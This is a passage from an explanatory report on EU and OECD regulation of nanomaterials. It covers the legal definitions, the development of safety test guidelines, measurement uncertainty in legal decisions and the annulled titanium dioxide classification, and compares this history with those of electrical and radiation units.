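A Commission recommendation has no legal force. It becomes binding only when a law adopts it, and the main EU laws have done so unevenly. At the time of the 2022 review they stood as follows:

| Law | What it covers as "nano" | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics (2009) | Insoluble or biopersistent materials, made intentionally, with an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nm | No |
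| Biocides (2012) | Natural or manufactured substances that meet the core of the 2011 definition | Yes |
| Novel foods (2015) | "Engineered" nanomaterials, made intentionally | No |
| Medical devices (2017, applied from 2021) | Materials that meet the core of the 2011 definition | Yes |
| REACH (amended 2018, applied from 2020) | "Nanoforms" of natural or manufactured substances that meet the core of the 2011 definition | Yes |

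The same powder can therefore have a different legal status under different laws. If 30 percent of its particles are small, it is not a nanoform under REACH. Its status in a face cream is less clear, because the cosmetics definition gives no threshold for the share of particles that must be small.

REACH, the EU's general law on chemicals, requires companies to register the substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Since January 1, 2020, its annexes have required companies to identify the nanoforms each registration covers. For each nanoform, or set of similar ones, the company must report the distribution of particle sizes by number, the shape, the surface area and any surface treatment, and provide safety information that applies to the nanoform. *Counting Small Particles in Electron Microscopy Images* points out that REACH thereby made the median particle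 size a binding legal criterion.

The nanoform rules took effect just over eight years after the recommendation, and measurement was only part of the reason for the delay. The biocides law adopted the definition within a year because lawmakers were already revising that law. The food and cosmetics sectors considered changing their older definitions, but when the Commission began reviewing the recommended one, they decided to wait for a better version. The review was due by December 2014 and ended in June 2022.

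The new definition does not automatically change the older laws either, because they contain the 2011 text instead of a reference to it. The biocides and REACH laws keep that wording until lawmakers amend them. CosmeticOBS's *The European Commission publishes its new Recommendation on the definition of nanomaterials* reported that the Commission planned to address the definition when it revised the cosmetics regulation. The EU amended that regulation in 2026, in a package called Omnibus VI. Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026) reported that Parliament adopted the package on October 22 and that it gives manufacturers more time to withdraw cosmetics containing certain hazardous substances. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reported that national governments approved it in November.

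### Whether the definition came too early

Andrew Maynard, who directed the Risk Science Center at the University of Michigan, had supported a legal definition but changed his mind as the evidence grew. In Nanowerk's *Why we don't need a regulatory definition for nanomaterials* (2011), he argued that particles can cause harm in different ways at sizes from tens of micrometres down to nanometres, and that no general rule applies only at the nanoscale. A Commission official had reportedly said the definition would ultimately be a policy decision. Maynard thought this should alarm scientists, because companies and consumers could no longer assume that evidence of harm decided how the law treated a product.

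Maynard repeated the argument in *Nature* in July 2011, and Hermann Stamm of the JRC, a co-author of its 2010 report, replied in August that a definition was "urgently needed". *JRC-IHCP Argues for Definition of Engineered Nanomaterials* (Bergeson, 2011) summarises the exchange. Maynard wanted regulators to use nine or ten attributes, including size and surface area, with certain values of each triggering action. Stamm accepted that nanomaterials vary widely but defended size as the best single test. He wrote that the aim was to identify materials for attention, "whether they are benign or hazardous" (quoted in NANOTEC's *Risk Factors*). The Commission adopted its recommendation less than eight weeks later, also stating that the definition disregards hazard and risk.

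Maynard was right, and the Commission agreed, that the definition does not separate dangerous materials from safe ones. But his alternative would have been harder to enforce, because laboratories that could not reliably measure one attribute would have had to measure nine or ten. The Commission also warned in its 2011 text that different methods might not give comparable results, and told people to use the best available ones until harmonised methods existed. Adopting the definition before the methods were ready was defensible because classifying a material as a nanomaterial mostly leads to requests for information. A company that wrongly classifies its powder as a nanomaterial pays for some unnecessary work. Failing to classify a real nanomaterial as one is worse, because the material may then escape the scrutiny it needs.

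The 2022 revision did not settle the dispute over risk. Of the 137 responses to the Commission's 2021 consultation, 74 came from industry and 8 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Most respondents wanted one definition for all sectors. The NGOs strongly opposed fixing the threshold at 50 percent, because even a small share of tiny particles might be harmful. The Commission replied that regulators could still act on materials below the threshold without calling them nanomaterials, and that the food safety authority already asked for information on some of them. No EU law had used the option of a lower threshold, although France's national register of nanomaterials included that option. The Commission recommended leaving the new definition unchanged for at least five years to allow time to add it to EU laws.

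## Adapting safety tests and reference materials to nanomaterials

A company that registers a nanomaterial in the EU has to report how harmful the material is as well as how large its particles are. Laboratories usually assess the harm with *test guidelines*, which are methods that the OECD's 38 member countries have agreed on for testing the safety of chemicals.

Test Guideline 202, for example, measures how toxic a substance is to *Daphnia*, a water flea a few millimetres long. The laboratory puts at least twenty young animals in each of at least five concentrations of the substance and counts how many can no longer swim after 48 hours. From this it calculates the EC50, the concentration that immobilises half the animals. In the EU, a substance with an EC50 of 1 milligram per litre or less must carry a label warning that it is very toxic to aquatic life.

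### Why other countries accept the result

A binding 1981 OECD decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data gives test guidelines their legal value. If a laboratory follows the guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice, regulators in every participating country must accept the data (Malta Initiative, 2025). Good laboratory practice covers how the laboratory plans, monitors, records and archives its studies. Six countries outside the OECD have also joined the system.

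A regulator that must accept a *Daphnia* study can still reach its own conclusion about the risk, but it cannot make the company repeat the test. *Setting off on the right path* (Pohl, Morel and colleagues, 2025) cites an OECD estimate that this mutual acceptance of test data saves governments and industry about €309 million a year.

The OECD also publishes *guidance documents* on how to carry out tests. These describe agreed good practice, but the Mutual Acceptance of Data does not cover them (Rasmussen, Sayre and colleagues, *25 years of research and regulation*, 2025).

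### When the test substance sinks

The *Daphnia* test works best with substances that dissolve. A dissolved chemical spreads evenly through the water, so the animals are usually exposed to about the concentration that the laboratory added. The laboratory can base its result on that "nominal" concentration if the actual concentration stays within 20 percent of it.

Particles, however, can sink. In still water a small sphere of diameter d falls at a speed of

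v = Δρ × g × d² / 18η

where Δρ is the difference in density between the sphere and water, g is the acceleration due to gravity and η is the viscosity of water. A titanium dioxide particle 50 nm across would sink less than a millimetre during the test. Clumps sink much faster, because the speed grows with the square of the diameter. A clump 1,000 nm across that was half water would sink 5 centimetres in about 16 hours, which is enough to reach the bottom of a small beaker.

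Suppose two laboratories test the same powder, which immobilises half the animals when its average concentration in the water is 0.5 milligrams per litre. The first laboratory breaks up the clumps, so the particles stay suspended, and it reports an EC50 of 0.5 milligrams per litre. In the second laboratory, the powder forms clumps like the one above, and the amount in the water falls steadily to zero over 16 hours. The average concentration over 48 hours is therefore only a sixth of what the laboratory added, so it has to add 3 milligrams per litre to immobilise half the animals. If it reports that nominal figure, the powder will not get the warning label that the first laboratory's result would require.

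The second laboratory could find the loss by measuring the concentration in the water, but it still wouldn't know how much the animals had received, because *Daphnia* also feed at the bottom, where the clumps now lie. Rasmussen and colleagues write that the dose inside the organism matters most for toxicity, and it is hard to measure. For example, zinc found in an animal exposed to zinc oxide may have entered as particles or as dissolved zinc.

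It is also unclear whether toxicologists should measure dose by mass, surface area or number of particles, and Rasmussen and colleagues report no definitive answer. A milligram of 50 nm spheres has ten times the surface area of a milligram of 500 nm spheres of the same material. If harm depends on surface area, the finer powder will look ten times as toxic per milligram.

In tests on cells in a dish, settling increases the dose instead, because the cells usually lie at the bottom. Particles can also react with the chemicals that the laboratory uses to read the result, or starve the cells by removing nutrients from the liquid.

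*Priority List for making OECD Test Guidelines and Guidance Documents applicable* (Heunisch, Bleeker and colleagues, 2024) identifies poor dispersion as a main cause of results that other laboratories cannot reproduce. It lists nine protocols for dispersing nanomaterials in liquid and describes the development of a single protocol for all nanomaterials as unlikely.

### From proposal to adoption

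Researchers who want to turn a method into an OECD test guideline first have to show that it is reasonably mature. Only a National Coordinator, an official who represents a country in the test guidelines programme, can propose it. If the coordinators accept the proposal, they add it to their work plan.

The method then undergoes *validation*, which tests whether it is reliable and relevant for its purpose. One laboratory repeats the test to see whether it gets the same result, and then several independent laboratories test the same materials in a *ring trial*. Experts draft the guideline and revise it after one or more rounds of comments, and the coordinators must agree on the final text. Under the procedure in OECD (2009), two higher committees then endorse it and the OECD's Council adopts it. Pohl and colleagues put the average development time at two to five years.

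The test of how quickly nanomaterials dissolve took much longer, thirteen years from proposal to publication. According to the OECD's *Draft Test Guideline on Determination of the Solubility and Dissolution Rate* (2025), the United States proposed it in 2013, and it was added to the work plan in 2014. Austria and Germany later took over. Experts commented on drafts in March and June 2025, and two rounds of wider consultation followed, the second ending in January 2026. The OECD published the test as Test Guideline 322 on July 2, 2026 (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026).

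In the simpler version of this test, the laboratory adds 100 milligrams of powder to each litre of water at pH 7, keeps the mixture in the dark for 24 hours and measures how much of the powder has dissolved. The longer version starts with 10 milligrams per litre, runs for 72 hours at three pH levels and can also show how fast the powder dissolves. The result helps to interpret a *Daphnia* test, because a powder that dissolves completely within minutes will behave much like an ordinary chemical.

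Test Guideline 127, published the same day, describes how to measure the dust a powder gives off when people handle it. According to the OECD's *Second commenting round on the Determination of Dustiness of Manufactured Nanomaterials* (2025), Denmark and France proposed the guideline in November 2018, so it took nearly eight years.

Other kinds of test can take just as long to be adopted. The OECD's *Work plan test guidelines 2024* (2024) lists a method for measuring the effects of chemicals on earthworms in the field, which had been on the plan since 2013 and would be adopted in 2025 at the earliest.

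### Twenty years of work on nanomaterials

The OECD set up its Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in 2006. From 2007 to 2013, the working party ran a programme in which 19 countries tested 11 materials.

In 2009 the working party published a preliminary review of the existing guidelines. The OECD concluded that many were applicable, some with conditions, but that others were inadequate because laboratories could not yet reliably measure, deliver and track nanomaterials. According to *EU Regulation of Nanobiocides*, the review covered 24 guidelines on harm to organisms in the environment. None had enough guidance on how to characterise the material, prepare it, check that it stayed stable during the test or express the dose, but the reviewers considered the basic principles and the effects being measured adequate. In a test like the one on *Daphnia*, laboratories could therefore still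 count the immobile animals but had trouble knowing what the animals had been exposed to.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on the Safety Testing and Assessment* (September 2013) advised member countries to apply their existing chemical laws and the test guidelines to nanomaterials, adapting both where necessary. It is not legally binding, but member countries are expected to do their utmost to follow it.

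In 2017, during Malta's presidency of the EU Council, Germany asked the European Commission for money and political support to adapt the guidelines faster. This led to the Malta Initiative, a voluntary network with no legal status, which 18 European countries now support along with EU bodies and industry. The OECD also published its first guideline specifically for nanomaterials in 2017, too soon for the initiative to have contributed much.

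| Test guideline | Completed | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | 2017 | Whether particles stay dispersed in water |
| 412 and 413 (revised) | 2018 | Harm from inhaling a substance for 28 or 90 days |
| 124 | 2022 | Surface area per unit volume |
| 125 | 2022 | Particle size and size distribution |
| 126 | 2023 | How strongly the particles repel water |
| 127 | 2026 | Dustiness |
| 322 | 2026 | Solubility and dissolution rate |

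Of these, only the two inhalation guidelines, which already existed for other chemicals, measure harm. The rest describe the material or how it behaves in air or water. This fits the 2009 finding that laboratories mostly needed better ways to handle and describe the particles.

REACH's requirement to report particle sizes took effect in January 2020, two years before the OECD had a guideline for measuring them.

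Advice on running the *Daphnia* test with nanomaterials, including how to keep the powder suspended, is in a 2020 guidance document that the OECD planned to update in 2025. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data, regulators abroad must accept a properly conducted *Daphnia* study, but the agreement doesn't cover the guidance document. Regulators might therefore have to accept the studies from both laboratories in the example above, depending on how each measured and reported the concentration.

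### What remained unfinished

The OECD reported to its Council that it had completed 15 projects on nanomaterials between 2017 and 2024 (OECD, 2025). Six produced test guidelines, four produced guidance documents and five produced study reports or reviews, so fewer than half produced a method covered by the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Another 15 projects were still open. At least three of those have since finished. Two produced the guidelines of July 2026, and the third updated the general guidance on preparing samples and measuring doses, whose release was announced in January (Nanotechnology Industries Association, 2026).

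The OECD also surveyed 14 countries and the EU. Ten of the 15 respondents said that the guidelines and guidance documents did not yet cover everything they needed, but 14 already used the guidelines for nanomaterials or encouraged companies to use them. Regulators can still act when a guideline is missing, because countries can also accept data from other scientifically valid methods.

The Malta Initiative's priority list of March 2024 contains a further 20 topics that no OECD project was fully covering. Heunisch and colleagues estimated that four would take up to three years, twelve would take four to six years and four would take longer. They scored each topic from 1 to 3 on its relevance to other tests (a), to regulation (b) and to industry (c), and on how quickly the work could be done (d). The total score was

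(a + b + c) × d

Stable dispersions came first with the maximum score of 27. Reproductive toxicity had the same top marks for relevance but scored 9 because the work would take more than six years. The formula is useful for choosing what to fund next, but it gives a low rank to important topics that need years of work, and those may need to start first.

Gov4Nano and NanoHarmony, two EU research projects linked to the initiative, supported thirteen OECD projects, according to the Dutch public health institute RIVM (2024). Both EU projects ended in 2023, before all thirteen OECD projects were complete.

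### Particles of known size

Laboratories can check their size measurements against reference materials. NIST has sold gold nanoparticles for this purpose since 2008, in nominal sizes of 10, 30 and 60 nm.

For its smallest reference particles, NIST gives a size of about 8.5 nm by atomic force microscopy and about 13.5 nm by light scattering, with uncertainties of 0.3 and 0.1 nm. The 5 nm difference is far larger than either uncertainty because the two methods measure different things. The microscope measures the height of a dry particle on a flat surface with a fine probe. Light scattering measures the particle as it moves in water, together with any coating and the water it drags along. NIST calls these "reference values" instead of certified ones because it had not fully investigated every possible source of error.

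The European Commission's Joint Research Centre sells silica particles whose size it certifies separately for each measurement method. One material, nominally 40 nm, is certified at about 42 ± 0.6 nm by light scattering and 33 ± 3 nm by centrifuge. The laboratory has to assume a density to convert settling speed in the centrifuge into size. If the silica is more porous than assumed, the particles settle more slowly and appear smaller than they are.

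A laboratory that gets 33 nm with its centrifuge therefore knows that it is using the centrifuge correctly, but not that 33 nm is the particle's one true size. These materials are also nearly spherical and well dispersed, unlike many commercial powders. Rasmussen and colleagues still list the availability of reference nanomaterials as an area that needs more work.

Laboratories running the *Daphnia* test can check whether their animals respond normally by exposing them to potassium dichromate. Because this chemical dissolves easily, the check cannot show whether a laboratory has dispersed a powder properly.

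### What the ring trials found

The guideline takes account of a ring trial and gives an EC50 range for potassium dichromate of 0.6 to 2.1 milligrams per litre after 24 hours. The highest acceptable result is 3.5 times the lowest, even though the chemical dissolves completely. Toxicity tests have always been much less exact than electrical measurements, so a nanomaterial test can be useful even if laboratories' results differ by more than a few percent. The sixfold difference in the settling example would still be too large, especially since it would add to the normal variation between laboratories.

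Particle size measurements are easier to reproduce. Electron microscope results in the NanoDefine tests agreed within a factor of two or better. The OECD's size guideline later went through a worldwide ring trial, and Analytik NEWS reported that the guideline made measurements of nanoparticles and nanofibres significantly more reproducible.

Several laboratories tested the dustiness of the same materials with the same methods, according to OECD (2026). The resulting guideline, the OECD's *Test No. 127*, still accepts six methods, including rotating the powder in a drum, dropping it continuously and shaking it in a tube. It also allows laboratories to express dustiness as a mass fraction, a number-based index or a rate of particle emission. Two companies can therefore both follow the guideline and report figures that aren't directly comparable. This is weaker agreement than the roentgen provided,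 although it may suit a property that depends on how workers handle the powder.

Some methods are at a much earlier stage. *Pre-validation of a reporter gene assay for oxidative stress* describes a small ring trial of a cell-based test, using titanium dioxide, silver and a coated iron oxide. The laboratories adopted the method readily, but the researchers thought it needed a larger validation study before regulators could use it.

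### Why it took so long

The people who develop the guidelines often blame a lack of money. NanoHarmony, which ran from 2020 to 2023, surveyed and interviewed developers, regulators and users. Drawing on that work, Pohl and colleagues explain that research grants often pay for developing a method but run out before the later rounds of comments. NanoHarmony supported eight OECD projects, all of which had to continue after it ended, according to CORDIS's *Towards harmonised test methods for nanomaterials*. The OECD likewise told its Council that progress depends largely on how much its member countries can spend on leading the work and providing experts.

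A country has to volunteer to lead each guideline project, and both 2026 guidelines changed leaders during development. According to the University of Vienna's *New OECD Test Guideline on Nanomaterials*, the dissolution test advanced after the German environment ministry paid for a team at the university to develop it, and the Fraunhofer Institute for Molecular Biology and Applied Ecology led the ring trial.

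Academic scientists have little reason to work on a guideline until it is finished. Universities reward new publications, and a researcher on a short contract may leave before the ring trial ends. Many academics do not know how the OECD process works. They also tend to want the best possible method, while a regulator needs the simplest one that gives enough information for a decision and that laboratories around the world can afford. *Environmental and Health Impacts of Graphene and Other Two-Dimensional Materials* reports that most toxicity studies of these materials use non-standard protocols, often because the studies are designed to explain how harm occurs. Even when such studies are good science, they can be of little use for deciding whether a product meets a legal requirement.

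These explanations come largely from people who would benefit from more funding. Pohl and colleagues acknowledge that small companies, contract laboratories, NGOs and policymakers were underrepresented in the survey and webinars, and that the answers are closer to individual opinions than to a representative sample. The dates give the explanations some support, since five new or revised guidelines appeared in the six years after the Malta Initiative began, after none in the working party's first decade. But the testing programme ended only in 2013, so some of those guidelines would probably have appeared anyway.

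Money explains only part of the delay. In 2009 laboratories could not reliably track nanoparticles during a test. Rasmussen and colleagues report that the instruments have improved substantially since then. They still usually cannot distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from the natural ones in soil or river water.

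## How good a measurement must be before a legal decision can rest on it

EU labelling rules rely on the *Daphnia* test, even though its highest acceptable result for the check chemical is 3.5 times the lowest. Whether the test is accurate enough depends on how close a substance's result is to the legal threshold. The "very toxic" label is compulsory if 1 milligram per litre or less of a chemical immobilises half the water fleas. A chemical with a result of 0.01 milligrams per litre would get the label even if the result were wrong by a factor of 3.5, but at 0.7 milligrams per litre the same error could change whether the chemical gets the label.

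A measurement is *fit for purpose* when its uncertainty is small compared with the distance between the result and the limit, so the same instrument can be good enough for one case but not another. A film badge that read 30 percent low was adequate for most radiation workers because their doses were far below the limit. An error of a tenth of a percent in the volt was acceptable for selling electricity, but not for a wattmeter contract with a tight tolerance.

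### A limit of 100

Suppose the law limits some quantity to 100, and the regulator's instrument has a *standard uncertainty* of 10, meaning that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. About one reading in twenty is then more than 1.645 × 10 below the true value. A regulator who wants 95 percent confidence that a product complies should accept readings only up to

100 − 1.645 × 10 ≈ 84

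With a standard uncertainty of 5, the regulator can accept readings up to about 92. A product exactly at the limit would then pass only 5 percent of the time. A policy that turns a reading and its uncertainty into a yes or a no is called a *decision rule*.

If the regulator has to prove a breach, the margin goes on the other side of the limit:

| Standard uncertainty | Highest reading that shows compliance | Lowest reading that proves a breach |
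|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 133 |
| 10 | 84 | 116 |
| 5 | 92 | 108 |
| 1 | 98 | 102 |

If the limit is 100 and the uncertainty is 10, a reading of 105 proves neither compliance nor a breach. The outcome depends on the *burden of proof*, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. With this reading, a manufacturer cannot get a product approved for sale if it has to prove compliance, and an authority cannot impose a fine if it has to prove a breach. If the authority must be 99 percent confident of a breach instead of 95 percent, it needs a reading of about 123.

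Both rules produce many wrong outcomes when the uncertainty is large. A product with a true value of 90 complies, but if the uncertainty is 10, a manufacturer who has to prove this will fail about 74 percent of the time. An authority that has to prove that a product with a true value of 110 breaks the law will fail equally often. Halving the uncertainty lowers the failure rate to about 36 percent in both cases. Better measurement therefore mainly helps law-abiding companies when they have the burden of proof, and the public when the authority has it.

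The same arithmetic applies to the mammography clinic that disputes a reading of 3.2 milligray against a limit of 3.0. If the agency has to prove a breach with 95 percent confidence and the standard uncertainty is 3 percent of the limit, it needs a reading above 3.15 milligray, so it wins. If the uncertainty is 6 percent, the agency needs a reading above 3.30 and loses.

These calculations assume that the stated uncertainty is right. The stated error of the British Association's ohm, for example, did not allow for the committee's mistake over self-induction. A regulator can follow a decision rule perfectly and still be wrong if the uncertainty calculation leaves out a large source of error. A nine-year dispute over titanium dioxide centred on an omission of this kind.

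### Titanium dioxide and the rats

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paints, medicines and toys. In May 2016 the French food and environmental safety agency, ANSES, proposed that the EU classify it as a presumed human carcinogen when inhaled. The Committee for Risk Assessment of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) received 514 comments on the proposal and in September 2017 recommended a weaker category, "suspected" carcinogen, according to ECHA's *Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling at EU level of Titanium dioxide* (2017).

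The European Commission followed this advice in a regulation dated October 4, 2019, although the General Court of the European Union, in *CWS Powder Coatings GmbH v European Commission* (2022), gives the adoption date as February 18, 2020. The classification covered powders in which at least 1 percent of the particles were 10 micrometres or less in diameter. Ten micrometres is a hundred times the upper size limit for a nanomaterial, but the most important experiment used nanoparticles.

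*Chronic inhalation exposure of Wistar rats and two different strains of mice* (Heinrich, Fuhst and colleagues, 1995) compared titanium dioxide with diesel exhaust and carbon black. Female rats breathed titanium dioxide particles, 15 to 40 nanometres across, for 18 hours a day, five days a week, for two years. The average concentration was about 10 milligrams per cubic metre. The rats then breathed clean air for six months. Of 100 exposed rats, 13 developed malignant lung tumours called adenocarcinomas, compared with 1 of 217 unexposed rats. Some exposed rats developed other lung tumours, both benign and malignant.

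ANSES gave the study a low reliability score, partly because it used only females and a single exposure level that varied from 7.2 to 14.8 milligrams during the experiment. ECHA's committee thought these weaknesses did not undermine the basic result.

An earlier study by Lee and colleagues, in 1985, found tumours only at 250 milligrams per cubic metre, and almost all of them were benign. Industry argued that this concentration was far too high for the tumours to count as evidence. The French proposal therefore depended heavily on the 1995 study, to which companies raised a similar objection.

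### How full the cells were

Cells called macrophages swallow particles that reach the lungs and help clear them away. If they take in too many, they slow down, particles accumulate and the lung becomes inflamed, a condition called *lung overload*. If tumours appear only under severe overload, any dust that filled a rat's lungs might have caused them, so they may reveal little about titanium dioxide itself.

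To judge how severe the overload was, the committee used a method that the toxicologist Morrow published in 1988 and 1992. Morrow estimated that clearance slows when particles fill 6 percent of the macrophages' volume and almost stops at about 60 percent. The macrophages in a rat's lungs have a total volume of about 25 cubic millimetres. The rats in the 1995 study had about 40 milligrams of titanium dioxide in their lungs after two years, and the committee took its density to be 4.3 milligrams per cubic millimetre. The share of the volume filled was therefore

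40 / (4.3 × 25) ≈ 37 percent

The committee rounded this to 40 percent, below 60, and judged the study acceptable. By the same method, the rats that developed tumours in the 1985 study had about ten times the amount that would almost stop clearance.

However, 4.3 is the density of a solid particle, and nanoparticles form clumps with gaps between them. A clump takes up more room than the same mass of solid material, so its density is lower. If the clumps were half empty, their density would be 2.15 and the result would be

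40 / (2.15 × 25) ≈ 74 percent

Any density below about 2.7 puts the result above 60 percent. Equal spheres packed at random, as tightly as possible, leave about 36 percent of the space empty, which gives a density of 2.75 and a result of 58 percent. Looser clumps would exceed the threshold. The committee's figure of 40 percent was 20 percentage points below the threshold, but uncertainty about this one density was enough to make up the difference. By the definition above, the calculation was not fit for its purpose unless the committee could justify the value of 4.3.

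The committee's opinion mentions clumping when it discusses how nanoparticles travel through the air and settle in the lungs, but not when it calculates how much of the macrophages' volume the particles filled.

### What the courts decided

Manufacturers, importers and users of titanium dioxide challenged the classification in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. On November 23, 2022, the court annulled the classification on two grounds, according to *The General Court annuls the Commission Delegated Regulation of 2019* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022). One was a "manifest error" in the overload calculation. The committee had used the density of single particles, but clumps are less dense and take up more of the lung, so the court found the committee's conclusion that the overload was acceptable "implausible".

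The other ground was that EU law allows this classification only for a substance with an "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, and that titanium dioxide was harmful only as fine dust in quantities that overloaded the lungs. The 1995 experiment gives this view some support, since Heinrich and colleagues found that tumour rates rose with total exposure, whichever of the three kinds of particle the rats inhaled.

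France and the Commission appealed to the Court of Justice, the higher court, which considers only points of law. It dismissed the appeals on August 1, 2025, but on narrower grounds. It held that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself that 4.3 was the wrong density, because that question needed a scientific assessment (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium*, 2025). The annulment still stood because the committee had not considered all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

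The courts faulted one step, converting the mass of the particles in the rats' lungs into a volume. The Court of Justice did not find that titanium dioxide is safe to inhale, that the true density was below 2.7 or that the rats' tumours were irrelevant to people. It also did not decide the dispute over "intrinsic property", because the first ground was enough to annul the classification.

### Repeatable, relevant and fully considered

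When people say a regulator needs "reliable" evidence, they can mean that other laboratories can repeat the result, that what was measured is related to the harm, or that the regulator considered everything relevant before deciding. A measurement can meet one of these requirements but not another.

Repeatability did not decide this case. The courts did not fault the tumour counts or the 40 milligrams of dust. Lee and colleagues had also found lung tumours in rats, but their experiment was too different to count as a repeat.

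Whether the tumours are relevant to human cancer is much more doubtful. *The hazards and risks of inhaled poorly soluble particles* reports that mice and hamsters did not develop lung cancer after long exposure to similarly high concentrations. In *No evidence for carcinogenicity of titanium dioxide nanoparticles in 26-week inhalation study*, even mice bred to be prone to cancer developed no lung tumours, though their inflammation may have been too mild or too brief to cause any. Studies of exposed workers have not linked titanium dioxide to cancer either, but ANSES noted that all had methodological limitations. The doubt about human relevance was a serious scientific objection to the classification, but the Court of Justice did not rule on it.

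The classification failed because the authority had not shown that it considered every relevant factor. The committee had to explain why it used the density of a solid particle for material that forms clumps. Testing more rats or measuring the dust in their lungs more precisely would not have replaced that explanation.

### How far courts should defer to scientists

Tamara Ćapeta, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice, had recommended in February 2025 that it overturn the General Court's judgment. Kila (2025), in *Titanium Dioxide*, quotes her view that "courts are not scientists and cannot become scientists". Ćapeta argued that when the science is uncertain, the law leaves the final interpretation to the Commission. The committee knew about clumping but still chose the standard density. She accepted that its explanation was insufficient, but argued that this did not prove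 it had ignored the problem. Judges could still annul a choice that was "scientifically impossible".

Courts also have a practical reason to defer to scientific committees. A scientific opinion on a complicated substance involves hundreds of choices, and a company with good lawyers can usually find one that the committee did not explain. The campaign group foodwatch called the ruling a setback for public health and accused industry of refusing to give the authorities adequate information about the nanoforms. If the accusation is true, putting the burden of proof on the authority rewards companies for withholding the data it needs.

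The Court of Justice replied that an authority has wide discretion but must be able to show that it used it. According to Kila, the court found nothing in the committee's opinion to show that the committee had taken clumping into account when it chose the density. Scientific uncertainty did not excuse the omission. Kila writes for a law firm that welcomed the ruling as a win for industry, but the court required only reasons that a judge could check, and left the choice of density to the scientists.

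The line between checking the reasons and judging the science is less clear than the court suggested. A judge who faults a committee for ignoring clumps has already made the scientific judgement that clumps matter. The legal scholar Bailleux argues that the court's distinctions show its reluctance to review scientific errors openly. It would be more candid to ask whether the missing factor could plausibly change the result. In this case it could, because a realistic density might move the rats from below the 60 percent threshold to above it. Ćapeta's case for deference would be stronger if the omission could have changed the result only from 37 percent to 39 percent.

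The committee could probably have met the court's demand without a new experiment, by repeating the calculation for several densities and reporting that some results exceeded 60 percent. It already had an argument for accepting the study despite such results. Some coal miners' lungs had contained 10 to 20 milligrams of dust per gram of tissue, and a rat reaches the 60 percent threshold at about 15 milligrams of coal dust per gram, so testing rats only below that threshold would leave out conditions that some workers had experienced. The companies would still have disputed this argument, and the "intrinsic property" objection might have defeated the classification anyway.

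## The three timelines side by side

The titanium dioxide classification is the closest that nanomaterials have come to the last of the six milestones, a legal decision that rests on a measurement, and the courts annulled it. Electricity and radiation got further, as the dates show:

| Milestone | Electrical units | X-rays and radiation dose | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical need | 1850s: faults in telegraph cables | 1896: doctors start using X-rays | 2006: OECD starts work on safety |
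| Provisional measure | 1864: British Association unit | 1904: coloured discs | 2008: gold particles of known size |
| Agreed definition | 1881: absolute ohm, in Paris | 1928: roentgen; 1953: rad | 2011: EU recommendation |
| Agreement between laboratories | 1911: same units in four countries | 1931: British and American standards | 2016: partial, for sizes well away from 100 nm |
| Entry into law | 1894: US, Britain and Canada | 1955: East Germany; 1957: US | 2012: biocides; 2020: REACH |
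| Legal decision that rests on the measure | Fines possible from 1902 (Germany) | Licences at risk from 1957 (US) | 2022: titanium dioxide classification annulled |

The bottom row is the weakest because histories of units mostly cover laboratories and committees rather than courts. For electricity and radiation, the row gives a date from which an authority could punish someone, but the first penalty may have come later.

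Only radiation measurement reached the milestones in order. Electrical units became law 17 years before four national laboratories agreed on them, and the EU legally defined nanomaterials while laboratories still disagreed about many powders.

### How long each field took

The British Association's committee began work in 1861. Electricians had a usable unit after 3 years and legislation after 33. The leading laboratories were using the same units in practice after 50 years and returned to absolute units after 87.

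The X-ray timeline usually starts with Röntgen's discovery in 1895. The roentgen followed after 33 years, absorbed dose after 58, the East German exposure limit after 60 and the American one after 62. The Atomic Energy Commission's *AEC Issues Effective Regulation on Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (1957) gives February 28, 1957 as the date the American rule took effect, 19 months after the commission proposed it, so writing the regulation took up very little of the 62 years.

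The OECD set up its working party on nanomaterials on September 14, 2006. The EU recommended a definition after 5 years, the first guideline written for nanomaterials appeared after 11, and the REACH requirements applied after about 14. The test methods are still incomplete after 20 years.

The timelines for electricity and nanomaterials start when a committee began work, in 1861 and 2006, but the one for radiation starts with the discovery of X-rays in 1895. The X-ray committee dates from 1925, and it agreed on the roentgen in 3 years. Counted from the start of committee work, all three fields look alike, with a workable definition after 3, 3 and 5 years.

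The definitions took much longer if all three timelines start earlier: 21 years for electricity, 33 for ionizing radiation and 16 for nanomaterials. The electricity timeline runs from 1843, when Wheatstone proposed a unit of resistance, until the British Association had one. The nanomaterials timeline runs from 1995, when toxicologists published the results of exposing rats to titanium dioxide nanoparticles, until the EU definition.

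The time it takes to reach the law is just as flexible:

- **Electrical units:** 1 year from the Chicago congress of 1893, or 33 from the committee of 1861.
- **Radiation limits in the US:** 3 years from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, or 62 from Röntgen's discovery.
- **Nanomaterials:** 1 year from the EU recommendation to the biocides law, or 14 from the OECD's working party to the REACH requirements.

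In each case the longer figure is at least fourteen times the shorter one, and both are correct. The short figures suit someone who takes over a nearly finished measure, but they make committees look faster than they are, because people tend to form a committee once the problem looks solvable. The long figures include years when hardly anyone was working on the problem. Neither is much use as a forecast until one knows which parts of the work already exist.

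### What sped the work up and what slowed it down

Commercial demand probably best explains the fast start in electricity. A cable company lost money whenever it sent a ship to the wrong place, and buyers and sellers both gained from an agreed ohm. But this demand fades once a measurement is good enough to trade on. The same industries tolerated an inconsistent legal volt until 1911, and then an ohm that was 0.05 percent too large until 1948.

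Powder makers have less reason to want a test, since classifying a powder as a nanomaterial mostly means extra work for them. This may be why the OECD's methods depend so heavily on governments and research grants.

Existing theory helped too. Ohm's law and Weber's absolute units were available in 1861, whereas toxicologists still have no agreed way to measure a dose of nanoparticles. But theory and demand are hard to separate for electricity. Hunt (2020) argues that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism had important roots in the cable industry. Maxwell joined the British Association's committee to look for evidence for his theory of light, and the committee existed largely to serve cable engineers.

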